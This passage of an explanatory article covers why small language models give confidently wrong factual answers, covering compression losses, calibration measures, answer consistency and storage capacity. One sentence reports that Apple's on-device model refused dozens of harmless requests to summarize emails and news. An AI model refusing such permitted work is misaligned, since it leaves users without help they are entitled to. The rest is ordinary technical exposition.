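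One test used 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and from Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and Pandey and colleagues counted wrong answers rated 80 or higher as confident errors. A second test had 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model should abstain from answering these or point out the mistake.

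| Model | Confident errors on factual questions | Confident answers to questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.0% | 26.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 54.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 12.7% |

The figures in the first column are probably too high, because a program graded the answers by exact match. They also depend on how the models rate their own confidence. Llama could have a lower figure because it knows more, abstains more, or just reports less confidence in its wrong answers.

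The difference on false premises is harder to dismiss. Apple's model accepted the premise in 76 of the 110 questions, and Ministral in 8. Apple's model is able to decline, since it refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarize emails, news and similar texts, while the other three models refused none. Apple's model declined about 1 of 150 questions that did have an answer.

In a smaller test from the same study, Apple's model answered 103 TriviaQA questions. Graded by exact matching, it was right on 43% and confidently wrong on the other 57%. With so few questions, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. TriviaQA is closer than SimpleQA to what people might ask a phone, and the model did much better on it than similarly sized models do on SimpleQA Verified.

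The researchers then looked for signs that could help a user spot the wrong answers. They measured 15 features, including length, readability and hedging words, in about 3,000 short, confident answers, and used them to train a simple program to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the program would pick the right one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the other three models, the figures were 54% to 64%.

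Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of the model they tested, and Apple can change the model in a system update. Their results therefore describe a version available by August 2026, which may differ from the one on a given device today.

False premises also caused errors in *Jais 3*, which tested models on HalluScore, a set of 621 Arabic questions, 266 of which have a false or unanswerable premise. Among the Gemma 4 models, accuracy rose from 33% for E2B to 38% for E4B, 55% for the 12B and 70% for the 31B. E4B had abstained far more readily than the two larger models on the other tests, but this didn't help it much here. Abstaining on an obscure question and noticing that a question makes no sense may be partly separate abilities, although these scores also cover the 355 questions of other kinds.

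### Compressed models

The Jais team ran all its models at 16 bits per parameter. Many people instead run compressed (quantized) versions, which round each parameter to fewer bits to save memory. The rounding slightly changes every calculation, and the compressed model gets some facts wrong that the original got right.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured this loss in four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They rounded the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, to four bits. In a further test, they rounded the parameters to four bits as well. Before rounding, they applied a standard transformation that reduces the damage by spreading out extreme values. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using the best settings they found for each model.

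| Model | 16 bits | Activations at 4 bits | Activations and parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.4% | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 50.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.3% | 41.1% | 38.5% |

With both kinds of rounding, the models lost 9 to 13 points. On Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches, accuracy fell from 14–22% to 9–15%. Exact matching lowers the scores of both the compressed and uncompressed versions. The test doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, but the prompt contained five worked examples, which encourage a model to answer every time, so most of the lost correct answers probably became wrong ones.

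Compression removed facts more often than it added lucky guesses. With only the activations rounded, each model lost 139 to 164 of its right answers across 2,000 questions and gained 44 to 58 new ones. The models mostly lost less widely known facts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured how widely known a fact is by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question. The compressed models lost 43% to 51% of their right answers on questions that none of the others could answer, and 6% to 9% on questions that all three could, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19%.

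*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the answers with the lowest confidence changed three to eleven times as often after compression as those with high confidence. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether low confidence explained which facts models lost in their own data. The odds of losing a fact fell by about half for each additional model that got it right. Once they accounted for this, the model's own confidence in the right answer added almost no information, so a model can lose an obscure fact even if its confidence was fairly high.

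Developers can easily miss this damage because they often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text (lower is better). With the best settings for rounding activations, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on the two question sets fell by 10% to 23% of its original value. Ordinary text consists mainly of common words and patterns, so losing rare facts hardly affects perplexity.

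The table doesn't include the most common formats for models downloaded for home use, which round only the parameters and leave the activations at higher precision. Rounding the parameters after the activations lowered TriviaQA scores by a further 2 to 7 points. Rounding the parameters alone might lower them by a similar amount, but the effects of rounding parameters and activations don't necessarily add up.

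More direct evidence on compressed parameters comes from programming. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models recommended software packages that don't exist. Storing the models at eight bits raised the rate moderately, and four bits raised it much more. In the most extreme case, the share of invented packages from a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 54% to 99% on one set of tasks. Few people would rely on a model that small for this purpose, and package names are a special kind of fact because one wrong letter makes them useless.

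*Saying, Not Knowing* tested small models in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. After heavy compression, the models could still use a rare word from the prompt in a sentence but could no longer define it. They did not lose common words in the same way. A possible reason is that GGUF stores the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back at higher precision than the layers in between. Copying a word relies mostly on those tables, while explaining it relies on the layers in between, which lose more detail. If so, a heavily compressed model can keep using a subject's vocabulary after losing many of the facts.

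## Confidence and consistency of answers

Wrong answers would do less harm if something in the response marked them as wrong. In the test of Apple's on-device model, text features such as length and hedging words gave almost no indication that an answer was wrong. Three other signals can be checked, but they don't always agree.

The most visible measure of a model's confidence is what it states, either in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" or, if the user asks for one, as a percentage. Another measure is the probability the model computes for its answer. In the made-up bridge example, "1932" had a probability of 8%, but chat apps rarely show this number. The last measure is agreement among repeated answers. If ten attempts all give 1932, the model is confident in this sense, however it words the answer. Agreement is informative only when the program samples at random, because greedy decoding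 repeats the same year even when its probability is 8%.

### Calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers and states 90% confidence in each. If it is well calibrated, about nine are right. If only six are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation even with ten answers, because a model with a true 90% chance of getting each one right would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time.

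Confidence usually varies between answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each bin out of *N* in total:

ECE = sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

In the example, all ten answers are in one bin, so the ECE is 0.30. The Brier score uses single answers instead of bins. It is the average of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the example, the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33.

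If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24, but a user still couldn't tell which four answers were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs discrimination more than calibration.

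### Stated confidence in large models

OpenAI asked its models to give a best guess and a confidence percentage for each SimpleQA question. Their answers were more accurate when their stated confidence was higher, but accuracy was consistently well below the stated percentage. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller "mini" versions. OpenAI also asked each question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

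The gaps are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 expert questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organized the test, published these results in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026):

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
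| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

This calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count more than in the ECE. GPT-4o must have stated an average confidence of roughly 80% to 90% to reach an error of 89% with so few right answers. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its lower error must come mostly from stating lower confidence. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

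Both tests also make models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use, because the test makers selected questions that models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence in 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong. A test made from those 100 questions would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used to select the questions.

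Selection is only part of the explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four difficulty levels of one task and found that overconfidence grew as the task became harder, because stated confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

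### Stated confidence in small models

The most detailed evidence on small models comes from Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, who ran eleven compressed models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a laptop. They answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose towards this nearly fixed level. The Gemma 3 family shows the pattern:

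| Model | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Science: AUROC | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: ECE | Misconceptions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23.7% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.22 | 0.54 | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 0.51 | 67.1% | 0.26 | 0.64 |

On the science questions, the 12B model looks well calibrated, but its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The highest AUROC for any of the eleven models was 0.66.

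A developer can correct the calibration afterwards. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into a more realistic one (Platt scaling). This cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on science from 0.69 to 0.03. But because the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order of confidence and the AUROC doesn't change.

Shen then looked for a confidence level above which a model could answer alone, with a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Shen found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on science, and the 14B model on misconceptions, where it could answer 44% of the questions alone. With a limit of 10%, Shen found none, partly because 200 questions are too few for such a strict guarantee.

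The probability a model computes for its answer can be a better guide to whether the answer is right than the confidence it states. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two in five models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.09 for the probability of the chosen letter. For Gemma 3 4B, both were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for the letter probability. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

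### How people read confident wording

Most answers don't state how confident the model is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states that users tend to read plain statements as confident assertions, and that people who rate responses often prefer confident answers whether or not the answers are correct.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how the confidence of an AI response's wording affects whether people rely on it. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. They relied on responses with strongly worded openings about 65% of the time, and on those with hedged openings less often. In earlier work, people had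 relied on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

A small model's strongly worded answers deserve less trust than people give them. Rathi and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to express certainty or doubt in its answers to English exam questions. Of its strongly worded answers, 38% were wrong, compared with about 41% of its answers in a baseline test. They multiplied 38% by the reliance rate in English (66%) to estimate that a person would accept a wrong answer in about 25% of cases where the wording is strong. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions and the participants never saw a complete answer.

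Users are also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty is high, though perhaps only slightly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low.

### Three forms of incoherence

If neither the wording nor the percentage is reliable, repeated questions may reveal more. A model's answers are incoherent if they do any of the following:

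- differ when someone repeats the same question, as when two attempts give 1932 and 1928
- differ when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, as when "When did the bridge open?" and "In what year did the bridge open?" get different years
- contradict each other across different questions, as when one answer gives 1932 for the opening and another has trains crossing the bridge in 1925.

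Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured the first form by asking multiple-choice questions ten times each. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically managed this on 50% to 80% of questions at a low temperature, a setting that makes sampling less random. The table shows results for two models on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test:

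| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% |

With more randomness, the 8B model gave consistent answers less often, but those answers were right more often (86%, up from 73%). Consistency is a poor way to detect the 70B model's errors, because the model gave nearly all of its wrong answers consistently.

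Rewording can matter just as much. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave their models the same school science questions in four prompt styles that differed in phrasing, instruction order, framing and whether they included worked examples. Accuracy differed between the best and worst styles by 5 points for Phi-4-mini and 37 points for Gemma 3 4B.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses rewordings of a question to separate two kinds of error. It calls an error a "confabulation" if the model answers every version wrong, and a "semantic illusion" if the model gets the original wrong but at least one rewording right. Lucky guesses can also produce semantic illusions, although the label suggests that the model has the fact and fails to produce it. A model that guesses among four options has a 76% chance of being right on at least one of five rewordings.

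Contradictions across questions are harder to count, because a program first has to work out which answers exclude each other.

### Questions that small models sometimes get right

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (February 2026), Ricco, Onofri and colleagues studied questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Tour de France or which film won the Oscar for Best Picture, and asked each for 2020 and for 2022. Ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered every question 150 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers. For each model, they kept only questions with at least five right and five wrong answers, which removed 22% of the questions on average.

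On the remaining questions, an average of 80.9% of the answers were wrong, ranging from 66.4% for Phi-4 14B to 87.6% for Mistral 7B. The filter removed questions that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong, so these are not overall error rates.

Several choices probably raised the rates. The researchers used what they describe as base models, which have had no post-training, and compressed them to four bits. The prompt asked for extensive, detailed answers, and the judge could mark a response wrong for any false claim, even if it named the right winner. The judge matched human labels in 88% of the cases checked. Some questions also had no winner, because Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest were cancelled in 2020.

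Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge, not from a lack of it. The filter keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right, which makes this conclusion partly circular. It also requires only five right answers in 150, which a model could reach by naming famous tennis players at random, without knowing who won.

The "geometric" part of the study converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar responses lie close together. Right answers tended to lie closer to one another than wrong ones. A program trained on labelled responses to each question then sorted the remaining responses into right and wrong, with an average accuracy of 87.2%. But calling every response wrong would have been correct about 81% of the time, and for Mistral 7B it would have been slightly more accurate than the trained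 program (87.6% against 86.8%). The method also requires someone to label dozens of answers to each question first, so it is of little use to a person who asks a question once.

### Asking twice

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) presents a method that takes less compute and needs only one extra question. A program asks the model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with "I don't know" added as an option in a random position. If the model's answer changes in any way, the program treats it as an abstention.

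They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four tests. Adding up their published counts for all 1,600 answers gives:

| First answer | Total | Unchanged | Switched to another option | Switched to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 956 | 807 | 138 | 11 |
| Wrong | 644 | 322 | 301 | 21 |

Half of the wrong answers changed, compared with 16% of the right ones. Discarding the answers that changed therefore reduces wrong answers from 40% to 20% of all questions, but also loses about 9 right answers per 100 questions. Under the scoring rule explained earlier, this is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

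The models rarely chose "I don't know" when it was an option. Nearly all the benefit came from switches between ordinary options, so asking again with the options in a different order might work about as well. The study doesn't include that comparison. It also leaves open how well the method would work on questions without options, where a program must first decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

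### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy addresses that problem by grouping answers according to meaning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A program samples several answers to the same question, and a second model judges whether each pair of answers implies each other. If so, they go into the same group. The program then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

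semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *q* × log₂ *q*),

where *q* is the share of answers in a group.

Suppose five attempts at the bridge question give "1932", "It opened in 1932", "1934", "In 1931" and "The opening was in 1928". The first two form one group with a share of 0.4, and each of the others has a share of 0.2. The entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.92 bits. It would be zero if all five gave the same year and 2.32 if they all gave different years. Without grouping by meaning, five different wordings of "1932" would also score 2.32, the maximum uncertainty for five answers.

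*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives a real example of the same spread. Asked a multiple-choice question five times, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D, A, B, D and C, which again has an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the cutoff, so the program passed the question to a model with 3 billion parameters, which chose the right answer, B. Passing on uncertain questions raised accuracy by about 21 points on average for this pair of models, though each test had only 20 to 50 questions. Taking five samples and calling the second model used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 30 to 120 for a single answer.

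Mudgal also reports that models below 3 billion parameters assigned almost 100% probability to every token of their answers, right or wrong. If so, probability would not help identify wrong answers from models this small. The report is hard to reconcile with the example, though, because a model that assigned 99.9% to "D" would almost never give four different letters in five attempts. The near-certain probabilities may result from how the program computed them.

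Semantic entropy cannot detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then zero. This may happen when the model has copied the error from its training text. Throughout Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B repeated its wrong answers so consistently that semantic entropy almost never detected them.

How often a model repeats the same wrong answer depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave identical output in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some data sets, when all samples agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

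Common misconceptions are especially hard to detect this way. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of only 0.58. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that Farquhar and colleagues treated confidently wrong answers as separate from the errors semantic entropy is meant to detect.

### Are larger models more incoherent?

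A larger model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be either more or less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the ICLR conference, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average. Their measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

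Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from inconsistency.

Researchers tested Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters and thinking switched on, on a general-knowledge test, with at least 30 attempts per question. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models'. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were equally or less consistent, although the researchers call this trend noisy. Larger models' errors were also less consistent in an artificial task, in which the researchers trained models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

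Error-incoherence can be higher for a model that is wrong less often. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If error is measured by squared distance, as in one of the paper's alternative versions, the bias term is 2(1 − *r*)² and the variance is 2*r*(1 − *r*), so error-incoherence equals *r*. A small model that never gets a hard question right scores 0, and a larger one that gets it right 40% of the time scores 0.4. Some of the rise on hard questions may therefore reflect larger models getting more of them right.

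The result seems to conflict with Pinhanez and colleagues' finding that a 70B model gave nearly all its wrong answers consistently. The length of reasoning may explain part of the difference. Pinhanez and colleagues generally allowed only three tokens per answer, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned. In long reasoning, an early random choice can change everything that follows.

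When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers can therefore correct errors that vary between attempts, but not an error the model repeats every time, such as a wrong year.

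## Why small models lack facts, and what search supplies

Repeating a question cannot produce a fact that the model's parameters do not hold. Small models hold fewer facts than large ones because they have fewer parameters, and they mostly learn facts that appear often in their training text. Search can supply some of the missing facts, but small models do not always use the results well.

### How much a parameter can store

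Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity using invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. Because the choices were random, one can calculate exactly how much there is to learn. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits of information. The birth city adds 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the major 6.6 and the employer 8.0, for a total of about 47 bits per person.

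The researchers turned these facts into short biographies of up to 20 million people, with varied wording, and trained models only on those biographies. They then calculated the minimum information each model must contain, based on how well it had learned the facts. After enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. With some further training, the models could also use these facts to answer questions.

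Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no facts or patterns. A model can predict such sequences better than chance only by memorizing them. If a model assigns probability *p* to a sequence, a compression program that uses the model needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store it. The number of bits this saves, compared with storing the sequence without the model, measures how much the model has memorized. As the researchers added data, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

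The higher figure measures how much arbitrary data a model can reproduce, while the 2-bit figure measures its knowledge of facts about named people. Neither figure holds for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another set of small models and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Multiplying these figures by 4 billion gives a range for a model that fits on a phone:

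| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 14.4 billion bits (1.8 GB) |
| Random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 3.2 billion bits (0.4 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times in training | 2 | 8 billion bits (1 GB) |
| Facts seen 100 times in training | 1 | 4 billion bits (0.5 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.8 billion bits (0.35 GB) |

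Eight billion bits could store the invented biographies of well over 100 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate, very roughly, that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. By that estimate, a 4-billion-parameter model has room for more than half of that knowledge. Yet Qwen3.5-4B, which is about that size, answered 87% of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrongly.

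One reason is that real models do not train on facts alone. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixing the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. At 1,000 appearances, it stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

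A model's training text also far exceeds what the model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 TB. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 3.6 GB, roughly 0.05% of that text. The same parameters must also hold grammar, programming languages and ways of solving problems.

The last row of the table matters to people who run compressed models, because in this experiment models lost no knowledge when their parameters were rounded to eight bits but lost about two thirds of it at four bits. In 2 GB of memory, a 4-billion-parameter model at four bits would hold 2.8 billion bits of facts, while a 2-billion-parameter model at eight bits would hold 4 billion. The researchers tried only one compression method on models that were already full, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

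### Test scores and size

If a model's size limits how many facts it can store, factual scores should rise with size, and better training should help them less than it helps other skills. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions had seven levels of obscurity, and the most obscure were about the founding years of little-known places and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

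The way Li chose the questions exaggerates this fit. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels, and dropped any that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong. But SimpleQA, which didn't filter its questions this way, gave almost as close a fit (90%) on the ten models with published scores.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that such a model stored nearly as many facts per parameter as an ordinary one. Gemma 4 26B A4B's capacity for facts should therefore be closer to that of a 26-billion-parameter model than a 4-billion-parameter one.

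Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not clearly different from zero, though the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year. Over a similar range of models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. So a small model from 2026 reasons much better than one from 2024, but it may know hardly any more facts.

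A model may also score low because it fails to produce facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these errors from those caused by missing facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A larger share of the bigger models' errors involved facts they had stored but could not recall. Ricco and colleagues' conclusion that wrong answers come mainly from failed retrieval may therefore hold for some mid-sized models, but does not fit the smallest ones.

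### Facts that appear often

Whether a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. It estimated that models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training text. The PopQA results described earlier, from the same year, showed the same pattern.

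The pattern has held in newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

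where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.18 on climate change, which has some 1.2 million works, and 0.03 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The formula also implies that making a model ten times larger helps as much as moving to a topic with about 1,600 times as many works, since 10^(1.48/0.46) ≈ 1,600. These figures are rough because the formula explains only 60% of the variation. The study also could not vary how often a topic appeared in training, so it shows only a correlation.

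The references show what the smaller models had retained. Llama 3.1 8B mostly recalled famous papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, including a "Smith" in every topic.

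Some facts about famous subjects are little known. Li found that for prominent institutions and places, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but 47% of those about founding years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may name a bridge while few mention when it opened. The 20 questions about bridges' opening years were about 22 points harder than the bridges' prominence would suggest, while questions about academic journals' founding years were about 20 points easier than the journals' prominence would suggest. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of those about capitals.

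### The theorem on facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues, whose argument about test incentives appears above, also proved that some errors follow from pretraining itself, even on text without mistakes. In words, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

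err ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *err* is the error rate and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in those examples, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap, for all responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*E*, between their total probability under the model and their share of the training distribution.

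The paper's example is a text in which 20% of birthday facts appear once. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so *sr* is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/*E* is about 0.005, and the term with *N* is about 0.015. With perfect calibration (δ = 0), the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million statements, the term with *N* grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. With 10,000, the minimum is below zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

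A model may well learn a birthday from one mention, so facts that appear once in the training text don't directly cause errors. The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate that the share of examples seen once is close to the chance that the next example will be new. If 20% of the statements concern people mentioned once, about 20% of further statements will concern people the text never mentioned. A calibrated model produces dates for such people about as often as similar text would, and almost all of those dates are wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text does not remove the problem, because the theorem also holds for text that includes them.

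The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each right answer is random, so nothing else in the text helps to predict it.
- The training examples are independent, and the test questions come from the same source.
- The text is free of errors, and there is one way to write each fact.
- The model is well calibrated in the sense of δ, as pretraining tends to make it.
- The model has not yet gone through post-training.

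The last assumption limits what the theorem implies for a chatbot. Post-training can teach a model to abstain on facts it lacks, which makes δ large and the minimum meaningless. The 2025 version of the paper, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the extreme example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

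The theorem also does not explain why small models do worse than large ones. Its minimum depends on the training text, so models with 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters have the same singleton rate if they train on the same text. Limited capacity is a better explanation for the difference. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gave the first version of the theorem, noted that it does not explain errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, although models were notorious for inventing references. The later paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store than a database. Smith and colleagues' results fit this, because the same kinds of references became more reliable as models grew.

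*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested actual models and found support for the general link between singletons, calibration and errors, but the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. The 18% therefore applies to an idealized problem and should not be used as a forecast for any particular model.

### Good at mathematics, poor at facts

Jais-3-3.7B, one of the small models in the earlier comparison, is much better at reasoning than at recalling facts. According to *Jais 3*, it scores 91% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American secondary-school students, but has an F-score of only 3.9 out of 100 on SimpleQA Verified. The model often abstains, which lowers its F-score, but this is not the main reason the score is low, because even at low effort, when it hardly abstained, it answered at most 8% of the questions correctly.

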